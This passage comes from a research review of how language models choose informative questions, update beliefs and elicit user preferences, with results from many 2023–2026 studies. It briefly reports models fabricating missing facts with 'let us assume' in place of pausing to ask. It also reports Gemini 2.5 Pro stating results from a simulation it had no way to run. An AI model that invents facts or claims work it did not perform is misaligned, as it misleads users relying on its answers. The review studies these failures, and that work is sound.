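Askers can also settle on one idea without saying so. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three tasks in which the asker looks for the highest reward instead of a rule. In the simplest, it picks points between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at each one. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. In the second task, the asker explores a tree in which some branches look good early and then stop improving. In the third, it sets 15 true-or-false switches.

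The models used all their queries but made many of them near the first good result. With 48 queries on the curve, GPT-5 reached 72% of the maximum height on average, GPT-5-mini 77% and Qwen2.5-7B 33%. A short program reached 97% by spreading 80% of its queries across the range and placing the rest near the best point. Its settings suit a curve with one narrow peak, so the comparison somewhat favours the program. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, although medium reasoning lowered GPT-5-mini's result to 58%.

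JafariRaviz and colleagues then split the 48 queries among two, three or four separate runs and kept the best result. This usually helped, even though it can't beat the best possible single run, which could include the same 48 queries. Three runs raised Qwen2.5-7B from 33% to 74% on the curve, and four raised GPT-5 from 63% to 94% on the tree. There were exceptions, such as GPT-5 falling from 78% to 74% on the switches with three runs.

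Splitting a query budget into several short runs helps when extending a single run adds little. In a new run, the model isn't committed to its first idea. If 12 queries find the peak 20% of the time and 48 queries find it 40% of the time, at least one of four independent runs of 12 will find it 59% of the time.

In rule discovery, no reward shows which run did best. Separate runs could still be useful, because an example that their rules classify differently makes a good next test.

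### Telling the three faults apart

An asker can fail the 2-4-6 task for different reasons and get the same final score. It may never have thought of the correct rule, "any rising numbers". It may have thought of that rule but tested only sets like 8, 10, 12. Or it may have announced its rule after three tests when a fourth would have refuted it, much as some models answered logic problems before they had enough facts.

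Weak tests can also cause a model to miss a rule it might otherwise have found. Wu, Zhang and Zhang asked models to identify hidden functions by choosing inputs. One function shifts the alphabetically lowest letter of a string by one place, the next lowest by two, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept entering strings already in alphabetical order, such as "abc", and concluded that the shift depends on a letter's position in the string. Both rules turn "abc" into "bdf". The input "cab" would have distinguished them, since the true rule gives "fbd" and the other gives "dce".

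Not every model fails this way. Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of these tasks, a higher share than the 12 first-year MIT students who tried them. It identified one formula with three unknown coefficients in three queries, the fewest possible.

The clearest way to isolate the choice of test is to remove the other two problems, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) does with simulated chemical reactions. The asker gets a list of 20 possible mechanisms, so it doesn't have to imagine the true one. It chooses five experiments, and after each one a program calculates how well every mechanism fits the data. The mechanism that fits best counts as the answer, so the asker can't fail by committing too early.

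The ten models tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified more mechanisms than a fixed set of evenly spread experiments did, but fewer than a program that simulated the mechanisms and estimated EIG. Weaker models could often describe how two mechanisms differed but had more trouble predicting what an experiment would show under each. Kuroki and colleagues found weaker evidence that these models also had trouble designing the experiment.

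Comparing a model's chosen tests with random ones is simpler but harder to interpret. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), where 11 models investigate simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, the open-source models did about equally well with random experiments as with their own. Their experiments may have been no better than random, or the models may have been unable to use better data. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), which uses a game about rules for arranging coloured blocks, avoids this ambiguity by calculating the EIG of each proposed test. An agent built on GPT-5-mini proposed tests that were close to uninformative. It won 44.5% of its games, while people won 73.3% of a subset of those games.

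None of these experiments measures all three faults in the same games, but a combination of their designs could:

- To measure the choice of tests, give the asker a list of rules that includes the true one, and compare its own tests with tests that a program selects by EIG.
- To measure imagination, let the program select the tests every time, and compare games with and without the list.
- To measure commitment, record the asker's best rule on every turn, as in Eleusis, and let the game continue after a wrong guess.

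The first comparison has to use the same list throughout because the list can also improve the tests. For example, an asker that sees the rule "any rising numbers" on a list has a reason to try 1, 2, 3.

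## Reasoning, code and training as ways to improve a model's own questions

An outside program can choose questions for a model, but this doesn't explain why the model chose badly. Changing the model itself gives more direct evidence of the cause. If reasoning in writing removes the fault, the model probably had the knowledge but not enough steps to use it. If only further training removes it, the model probably hadn't learned the skill or the habit.

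The belief is a good place to start, because an error in it can lead to a poor question even if the rest of the EIG calculation is correct.

### A betting test for consistent probabilities

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal first tested whether models' probabilities obey the basic rules of probability by looking for *Dutch books*, sets of bets that are certain to lose money. In separate conversations, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% probability that it would not. If the winning ticket pays $1, someone who buys a ticket on each outcome at these prices spends $1.23 and always gets back $1.

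The test covered three rules, with ten sets of forecasting questions for each:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- A narrower event can't be more probable than a wider one that includes it. Gemini gave 60% to Russia holding at least 70% of the Donbas and 80% to it holding at least 75%.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict and 10% to a death toll in "four figures".

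When each question had its own conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen2.5-32B usually broke the rules in more than half of the sets. When the questions in a set shared one conversation, Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 sets and Gemma in one.

Some of the inconsistency between conversations may be random, because the models' replies vary between attempts and even a tiny difference counted as a violation. Within one conversation, a model can see its earlier answer and subtract it from 100%, so the better result there shows that the models can apply the rules, but not that they hold a stable belief. This matters for programs such as BED-LLM, which collect probabilities through many separate calls.

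### Beliefs about invented proteins

Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, so Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld to check them against the right answer. It is a set of invented worlds in which the asker has to identify a protein. A language model makes up the names and a program draws the numbers at random, so no model can know the answers from its training. Each world has eight proteins, eight hidden attributes and six experiments. The model receives the full description, the starting probabilities and the results so far, and states the probability of each protein.

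In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. In a smaller example, four proteins are equally likely and an experiment measures an attribute at −1.47. For Xylocorein, this attribute follows a bell curve with a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, which has a height of 0.354 at the measured value. The height is 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two proteins. Xylocorein's probability is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%.

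Without written reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave Xylocorein 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7%. With reasoning, it matched the exact answer to three decimal places.

The full experiment, with 40 runs, showed the same pattern. Without reasoning, the beliefs of all five models (Qwen2.5-32B, Phi-4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.6-35B) moved far from the exact belief after a few experiments. The newer models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than chance. With reasoning, which only the two Gemma models and Qwen3.6-35B support, beliefs stayed close to exact regardless of the number of results. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off at the length limit.

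These models could evidently apply Bayes' rule, but needed space to write out the steps. Similarly, Qwen3-8B won the city game far more often with written reasoning. This reasoning can be much longer than necessary, because the models often rechecked answers that were already correct.

Twenty Questions has no exact belief to compare a model's belief with, so Filbry and colleagues compared each model's overall judgement of whether an animal fitted all the answers with a belief calculated from its judgements of each answer. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The comparison between models with and without reasoning is less clean here than in ProteinWorld, because the researchers took the probabilities of models without reasoning from their odds of replying "yes" or "no", but had the reasoning models write theirs as numbers.

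### The effect on later experiments

To see whether these errors mattered, Filbry and colleagues had a program, rather than the model, choose each experiment, or each question in Twenty Questions, by its expected information gain (EIG) under the model's belief. In a separate run, a program with a correctly updated belief made its own choices.

In both games, every model without reasoning gave the right answer a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the program with the correct belief did. Reasoning narrowed the gap for all three newer models, and Gemma-4-31B matched the program in ProteinWorld.

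A wrong belief can cause this gap by leading the model to choose a worse experiment or to misread the results. In ProteinWorld, misreading probably matters more by the end. There are six experiments and six rounds, so if the program never repeats an experiment, both runs finish with the results of all six. The 30-point loss is therefore strong evidence that the models misread results, but weak evidence that their beliefs led them to choose poor experiments.

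### Problems that need a simulation

In ProteinWorld's hard version, the attributes influence one another, and each experiment's noisy result depends on several of them. No short formula gives the answer, so the practical method is to simulate many proteins and count how often each kind produces the observed results. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's beliefs after two experiments in a small example.

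| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

With reasoning only, Gemini recognised that it needed a simulation and reported results from one, although it had no way to run it. When told not to simulate, it used a rough argument that ruled out two proteins with a combined probability of 42%. In a longer investigation, later evidence could not make those proteins plausible again, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

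The two results in this example provide very little information. The reference belief is only 0.06 bits (in Kullback–Leibler divergence) from giving all four proteins equal probability. Gemini's belief using reasoning alone is about 1.5 bits from the reference, so it would have been much closer if it had ignored the results.

With access to Python, Gemini wrote a working simulation with a million samples per protein. Across all runs, using code brought both its average error and its gap to the reference program close to zero. Without code, it had identified the right method but could not carry it out.

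The reference answer is approximate because, as Filbry and colleagues describe it, it treats the results of different experiments as independent once the protein is known, even though two experiments can depend on the same attribute. Gemini's program avoids this by checking both results against the same simulated attributes. In the example, its answers and the reference answers differ by at most 1.4 points.

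### Whether an outside program is still necessary

Another test compared BED-LLM with letting the models choose their own questions. Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.6-35B, all with reasoning, tried to identify 40 animals, first with BED-LLM and then with only a prompt that described the procedure: list up to ten possible animals, propose up to ten questions, calculate the EIG of each and ask the best one. The models did about as well with the prompt as with BED-LLM, and sometimes better.

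Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models may no longer need such a strict outside procedure. However, with 40 games, each success rate has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, so the test could miss a moderate difference. The prompt also told the models what strategy to use, so the test does not show whether they would have used it on their own.

Calculated questions did not improve GPT-5's targeting score in Battleship, which fits the conclusion. But the outside calculation in CA-BED greatly improved the results of a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, in Twenty Questions. Whether a model needs outside help seems to depend on whether it reasons at length, knows what procedure to follow and can do the calculations.

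Keeping the belief outside the model still has one clear use, when an assistant returns to a problem later. Models in the betting test contradicted themselves between conversations, so the assistant needs a written record of its belief. Filbry and colleagues recommend such a record, partly because people can inspect it.

### Training on pairs of better and worse questions

Reasoning and code don't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) was an early attempt to improve a model's questions by changing its weights. It used Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small and now very old model, and games with a list of eight candidates.

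The model produced its own training data by writing a question and then answering it "yes" or "no" for each candidate. If the question did not split the candidates evenly, the program prompted the model for another until one did. This gave 55,000 pairs, each containing a question that split the candidates evenly, worth 1 bit, and one worth less than 0.8 bits. Direct preference optimisation then made the better question in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

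The worse question in each pair had to provide less than 0.8 bits. With eight candidates, this ruled out a 3-to-5 split (0.95 bits) and a 2-to-6 split (0.81 bits), so the worse question either singled out one candidate or was redundant. With four or two candidates left, after one or two even splits, only redundant questions fell below the limit. The pairs therefore taught the model to avoid redundant questions and early guesses, but not to choose between reasonable splits.

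For comparison, Mazzaccara and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate dialogues in which every question made an even split. The last two columns of the table cover only the games the model won.

| Hidden items | Training | Games won | Questions | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar categories | none | 56.7% | 7.1 | 0.34 |
| | imitation | 46.6% | 4.6 | 0.41 |
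| | pairs | 68.9% | 5.2 | 0.45 |
| Everyday things | none | 51.1% | 7.5 | 0.29 |
| | imitation | 42.2% | 5.4 | 0.31 |
| | pairs | 61.1% | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Celebrities | none | 71.1% | 7.6 | 0.35 |
| | imitation | 46.7% | 5.5 | 0.39 |
| | pairs | 72.2% | 5.1 | 0.47 |

Training on pairs made the questions more informative in all three sets, including celebrities, which never appeared in training. The evidence that it also increased wins is weaker. The win rates are consistent with only about 90 games per set, and Mazzaccara and colleagues report statistical significance for the number of questions and the expected information gain (EIG), but not for the win rate. The trained model still needed well over the ideal of 3.5 questions.

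Training by imitation improved the questions but lowered the win rate. The training data may have left out the last step of many games, because naming the only remaining candidate has an EIG of zero and so can't count as an even split. In a harder test with 29 candidates, training on pairs raised the win rate from 17.2% to 31.0%, while the average EIG fell slightly. Those win rates probably represent just 5 and 9 wins.

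### Paying for the calculation during training

Mazzaccara and colleagues needed a list of candidates and a fixed set of question pairs. Hartmann and colleagues removed both restrictions with Amortised Sequential Information Gathering (ASIG). *Amortising* a calculation here means doing it many times during training so that the finished model can ask good questions without it.

ASIG does not give the model ideal questions to copy. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training makes the ones with higher scores more likely:

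1. The program takes a half-finished game of Twenty Questions and has the model continue it in eight different ways, each up to three questions long.
2. It calculates the EIG of the first question in each continuation, with the same kind of candidate list and answer probabilities as BED-LLM.
3. It adds a score for the outcome, with 5 points for naming the target and −1 for any other question.
4. It adjusts the model to make the continuations that scored above the group's average more likely.

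Early in development, the model rarely made a specific guess. Hartmann and colleagues therefore used only the outcome score in the first half of training and added expected information gain (EIG) in the second half. The training set had 1,000 targets in 20 categories but no animals or plants, which they kept for the test.

| Asker | Targets | Original model | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
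| Qwen2.5-7B | Animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but added only 4.2 and 1.8 points to the larger model's. It ran as fast as the original model, while BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better questions, because the smaller model also made specific guesses earlier and the results do not include its average EIG before and after training. In one game that it won, it guessed a pine, a cedar and a spruce before the correct answer, a fir. Hartmann and colleagues leave the separate effects of the two scores to future work. The obvious first step would be to train one copy with the outcome score alone.

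The skill transferred only slightly to MediQ, the test in which a model questions a simulated patient. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy hardly changed (54.1% to 54.2%), and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often. These small changes give little evidence that Twenty Questions teaches a general ability to gather information.

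### Learning from a teacher that is often wrong

Training can also target a model's beliefs instead of its questions. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the assistant recommends flights without asking any questions. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in four features, such as price and duration, and the 624 simulated users have different preferences.

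A program that applied Bayes' rule was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most models barely improved between those rounds. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B did best, going from 45% to 58%. People went from 39% to 47%.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. One copy of each learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. The other learned from the Bayesian program's best guesses, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the final round. None of the models trained on hotels or shopping.

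| Model | Task | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| | Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| | Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | Flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| | Hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| | Web shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| | Hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |
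| | Web shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training on the Bayesian teacher's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers in every row. Suppose the evidence so far gives flight 2 a 60% chance of being the user's choice. A teacher given the user's actual choice recommends flight 2 in 60% of such conversations and another flight in the rest, based on information the learner doesn't have. The Bayesian teacher recommends flight 2 every time, so each example shows the learner the best guess given the evidence.

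With unlimited examples, a model trained on the correct answers could still learn the right probabilities, because these best predict the users' choices. The Bayesian teacher probably works better because it provides a clearer training signal when the number of conversations is limited, here to ten for each simulated user.

In the follow-up study *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the two trained versions of Gemma. They used a simple formula to read each model's belief about the user from its internal activity, then calculated which flight that belief should have led to and compared that flight with the Bayesian program's choice.

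| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Agreement of its own recommendations | Agreement when a program used its internal belief |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Trained on correct answers | 69% | 78% |

The version trained on correct answers had useful information that it did not use in its recommendations. When Tsvilodub and colleagues overwrote part of each version's internal belief, the version trained on Bayesian guesses usually changed its recommendations to match the new belief. The version trained on correct answers did so at a rate little better than chance. Askers in several guessing games also seemed to have enough information and fail to use it, but this experiment gives more direct evidence because it measures the belief separately from the choice.

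Real users were harder to predict, partly because their choices did not always match their stated preferences. The original models predicted these users' choices well after one round and then stopped improving. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without this training often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Such a rule works for many people, so a model can do well on a test with typical users without learning about each one.

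### Learning when to pause

An assistant also has to notice that it needs to ask. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems after removing a sentence that gave a necessary number. The models often expressed doubt, with phrases such as "we need to know", but then continued with "let us assume". Across three sets of incomplete problems, an average of nearly half the response came after the first sign of doubt.

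The GRIL training method gives the model up to four turns. If the model tries to solve an incomplete problem, it gets negative feedback. If it pauses to say that the information is insufficient, it receives the missing sentence and can continue. It earns a reward for pausing, which halves with every turn it waits, and a larger reward for the right answer. Half of the training problems are complete, and pausing on those brings a penalty, so the model can't succeed by always pausing.

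The first figure in each cell of the table below is the share of incomplete problems that the model recognised as incomplete, and the second is the share it eventually solved. For the third column, the prompt included a warning that information might be missing.

| Model | Original | With a warning | Trained by imitation | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% / 1.8% | 45.7% / 21.0% | 64.6% / 31.6% | 90.8% / 61.6% |
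| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% / 20.6% | 81.5% / 54.9% | 90.3% / 62.7% | 88.0% / 73.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% / 16.0% | 79.2% / 44.6% | 82.4% / 48.4% | 84.6% / 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% / 41.3% | 88.9% / 66.7% | 92.8% / 63.6% | 96.5% / 72.8% |

A warning alone produced much of the improvement, especially in the three models other than Qwen2.5-1.5B. Those three models could already recognise most incomplete problems but did not do so by default. GRIL trained models to pause by default, with few false alarms. On a mix of complete and incomplete problems, 96% of those that the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B flagged as incomplete were incomplete.

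The final success rate also depends on mathematical skill, which GRIL improved. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on complete problems from the same source rose from 52.0% to 69.7%, so not all of its gain on incomplete problems came from pausing.

GRIL tests whether a model stops when information is insufficient, but not whether it can ask a useful question. The model only has to report that something is missing, and the program then supplies exactly the right sentence. In QuestBench, models had to identify the missing fact themselves, and they often chose the wrong one even for problems they could solve.

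### Whether training on complete answers causes the problem

Qiu, Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model to answer when it should ask, because it rewards producing an answer and gives the model no way to learn that some problems don't have one yet. The responses that move from "we need to know" to "let us assume" fit this account, and so does the large effect of rewarding the model for pausing.

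But a training method can fix a fault that earlier training did not cause. None of these studies varied the original training and measured how well the resulting models asked questions. The GRIL experiment also did not include a copy of the model trained with the same amount of reinforcement learning on complete problems only. If that copy became less likely to pause, the case that earlier training caused the fault would be much stronger.

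Another possible explanation for the warning's effect is that it removes an assumption the model learned from ordinary text, before any training with rewards. People who set a mathematics problem normally include everything needed to solve it, so a model may have learned to expect this.

Bayesian teaching only partly supports the claim. Training on correct answers was less effective than training on Bayesian guesses, and it left some of the model's information unused. But it still raised Gemma's accuracy on flights from 37% to 61%, so correct answers taught the model a good deal about handling uncertainty. The flight assistant asked no questions, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of training affects questioning.

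The training studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), all much less capable than the leading models of December 2026. ASIG helped the larger of its two models much less than the smaller one, so the gains may not carry over to stronger models.

Reasoning models complicate a broad version of the claim. Developers train them largely by rewarding correct answers to complete problems, yet written reasoning improved belief updating in ProteinWorld and results in the city game. However, Qiu, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models often invented missing facts, and suggest that reinforcement learning makes this more common. Rewarding answers may therefore make a model better at working out what to ask but less likely to ask.

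## Learning a user's preferences in a few questions

In most of the tasks so far, the asker looked for a fixed answer, such as a city, a ship or a missing number. An assistant that recommends articles or restaurants instead has to find out what a particular person likes. Nobody can list every possible taste, so a program has to describe people more simply, such as with a few numbers or a paragraph of text. It can't learn anything that the description leaves out.

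Answers about preferences are also less certain than answers about facts. An animal either is or isn't a mammal, but someone who loves science may still pick a cooking article on a given day. Some people have no opinion until they hear the question, so the question helps create the preference. Users also lose patience, and few would answer twenty questions to get a restaurant recommendation.

### Free interviews

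In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their choices. They called this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). The experiment had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

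The researchers prompted GPT-4 directly to choose its questions. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up examples for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles instead. The score was based on the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual choices, and was higher if this probability improved early.

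The interviews often gave GPT-4 more useful information than the paragraphs or labels did. People also found the interviews less effort and said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. This helps the user, but it also means some preferences may have formed during the interview. The test came straight afterwards, so it didn't measure whether those preferences lasted.

### Choosing comparisons by information gain

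GATE had GPT-4 choose the questions, whereas Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, had a program choose them by expected information gain (EIG). In their method, OPEN, GPT-4 first lists ten features that might affect which news articles a person reads, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.

The program's belief is a set of imaginary readers, or personas. Each persona has a positive or negative weight for every feature. The program draws the starting weights from bell curves centred on zero, with wider curves for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher. (The printed formula multiplies the width by 1.2 − 0.12*i* for the feature ranked *i*. If the ranks run from 1 to 10, the last feature has a width of zero, and the program can never learn anything about it.)

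Each question asks the user to choose between two options with two features each, which allows 990 different comparisons. The program picks the one with the highest EIG, and GPT-4 puts it into ordinary language with an example of each option. The probability that a persona chooses option A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)}}$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the sums of the persona's weights for the features in each option.

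Suppose there are only four features and four equally likely personas. Option A is an article about science and cooking, and option B is one about politics and celebrities. The last column shows each persona's probability after the user chooses A.

| Persona | Science | Cooking | Politics | Celebrities | $U_A - U_B$ | P(A) | After "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
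| 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The average probability of A is 50%, so the answer has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the correct persona would still leave an average of 0.56 bits, so the EIG is the difference, 0.44 bits.

After the user chooses A, the average weight rises from 0 to 0.91 for science and falls from 0 to −0.46 for celebrities. The weights for cooking and politics move by only 0.11. The predicted chance that this user would prefer a science article to a celebrity article rises from 50% to 76%. The program then fits a new bell curve to the reweighted personas and draws a new set from it, which keeps a single persona from dominating the estimate.

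Now suppose one option were cooking and politics and the other were science and celebrities. The average probability of each choice would still be 50%, but personas 2 and 3 would have no preference, and the other two would have only a mild one. Even if we knew the right persona, about 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the choice would remain, so the EIG would be only 0.08 bits.

### Testing OPEN with people

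About 40 people in each group answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of New York Times articles. The score measured how much and how early the predictions of their choices improved.

To isolate the effect of question choice, Handa and colleagues tested OPEN's questions against comparisons that GPT-4 chose itself, and used OPEN's formula to make predictions in both groups. OPEN's questions scored higher, so calculating EIG seems to have helped with real people as well as in games.

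However, when GPT-4 also made the predictions, its open-ended questions scored far higher than either kind of comparison. OPEN still had the best overall result because its formula predicted choices from the answers much better than GPT-4 did, though the formula can't use free-text answers. OPEN's advantage over open-ended questions therefore comes partly from how it uses the answers, and a method that combined such questions with an explicit belief about the user's preferences might do better than both.

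People's own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly, and Handa and colleagues conclude that such rankings are a poor guide to people's preferences. This may be partly because a ranking does not show *how much* more one feature matters than another. OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its learned weights to a ranking.

People were also poor judges of the questions. They felt GPT-4's comparisons had covered their preferences well until they saw the test articles. Some who answered its open-ended questions complained of repetition, and one wrote that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'".

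### Film recommendations after five questions

OPEN can't learn about a taste that its ten features don't cover. BED-LLM, the program that calculated the best question in Twenty Questions, avoids a fixed list by describing each possible user in a paragraph. To test this on film recommendations, Choudhury and colleagues took the ratings of 200 real people from MovieLens, a public data set, and had OpenAI's o3 write a profile of each person's taste.

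A language model then used each profile to play that person. The asker could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific answers and "none of the above". After every question it recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated each film from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the profile.

BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from direct prompting, most clearly when the asker and the answerer came from different model families. Direct prompting came closer to BED-LLM on this task than in Twenty Questions.

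A simpler version of BED-LLM, which asked the question whose answer was hardest to predict, did no better than direct prompting. The answer to a question about ice cream can be hard to predict and still reveal nothing about someone's taste in films.

In Twenty Questions, the same shortcut still easily beat direct prompting. Knowing the animal settles most facts about it, but a paragraph about someone's taste in films leaves many of their answers open, so an unpredictable answer is more likely to be unrelated to the target.

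The EIG in this experiment is also a rough estimate. The program aimed for at least five candidate profiles, compared with 15 candidates in Twenty Questions, and chose among eight questions on each turn.

Another weakness of the ratings is that the model that scored the films was given the same profile used to produce the answers. For a firmer test, researchers could use the original data to write each profile from half of a person's ratings, then check the recommendations against the films in the other half.

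### One to three hidden preferences

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated user a short list of hidden preferences. In one task, the asker had to answer the user's question in a way that respected one to three hidden preferences. In another, it had to summarise a text for a user with two or three such preferences. The benchmark also includes Twenty Questions.

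GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions, and GPT-4o simulated the user. The four askers are all small and much older than the models in use in December 2026. Each asker could ask up to ten questions and wrote a complete answer after each reply. A second copy of GPT-4o judged each answer against all the hidden preferences, and the conversation ended as soon as an answer passed.

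The table averages the four models' results for the question-answering task. A failed conversation counts as ten turns.

| Topic | Success, 1 preference | 2 preferences | 3 preferences | Turns, 1 preference | Turns, 3 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 97% | 91% | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Personal finance | 83% | 76% | 81% | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Pet ownership | 86% | 76% | 69% | 4.1 | 5.4 |
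| Restaurants when travelling | 83% | 44% | 39% | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Shopping | 62% | 42% | 32% | 6.1 | 8.4 |

The topic affected success more than the number of preferences did. For individual models, success ranged from 17%, for Qwen2.5-7B on shopping with three preferences, to 100%. But each topic had only ten users, so a few unusually easy or hard lists could explain part of the difference. In the summary task with three preferences, success ranged from 44% for Mistral 7B on patents to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B on science papers.

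The turn counts mostly reflect failures. In the shopping task with three preferences, successful conversations averaged about five turns, compared with 8.4 for all conversations.

One example shows how an early choice of topic can waste questions. The user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then formal or casual dining, and its third question, about dietary restrictions, revealed the preference. Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions of India, dishes from one region and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

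The simulated user also made up tastes that were not on its list. It told GPT-4o-mini that it liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food, and told Qwen that it wanted to explore the cooking of Maharashtra. The judge ignored these replies, so a sensible question that got an informative answer could still add nothing to the score.

Success rates may also overstate what the askers learned. A sensible general answer may satisfy a hidden preference by chance, and the benchmark has no baseline in which the model answers without asking questions. For one medical preference, GPT-4o-mini succeeded after an average of only 1.8 turns.

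The judge's mistakes add to this problem because the asker has up to ten attempts. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of bad answers and its mistakes were independent, an asker that learned nothing would still pass about 40% of the time. Tsaknakis and colleagues had three Claude models check the judge and found that it had followed its instructions in 74% of conversations.

In a variation of the summary task, the user could comment on each draft instead of answering the question. With three preferences, GPT-4o-mini's success on patents rose from 64% to 100%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's success on Wikipedia articles rose from 67% to 80%. These models could usually satisfy the preferences once the user had pointed out what was wrong. But the most common errors in the question-answering task were forgetting a preference later in the conversation and applying it only partly, so better questions would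 not prevent every error.

### Training a questioner on user profiles

GPT-4o-mini found the Mumbai preference sooner partly because it kept asking general questions for longer. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to work from general questions to specific ones.

The training data began as complete profiles of film tastes, which a language model had written from MovieLens ratings. Gemini 2.0 sorted the details in each profile from general to specific and wrote questions that would reveal them. A program then removed the details one question at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. This produced a series of partial profiles, each paired with the question that would recover the next detail. Gemma 7B, a small open model, learned to produce that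 question from the partial profile.

In the test, the model began with an empty profile and asked a simulated user up to ten questions. It usually asked about genres and periods first, then directors and visual style, and finally details such as humour and special effects.

The researchers measured how closely the wording of the resulting profile matched the original. Training raised two measures of overlap, ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. These gains are large, but the profiles use recurring headings such as genre and director, so a model can learn to ask about those headings without learning which question would reveal the most about a particular person. The study did not test whether the new profiles led to better recommendations.

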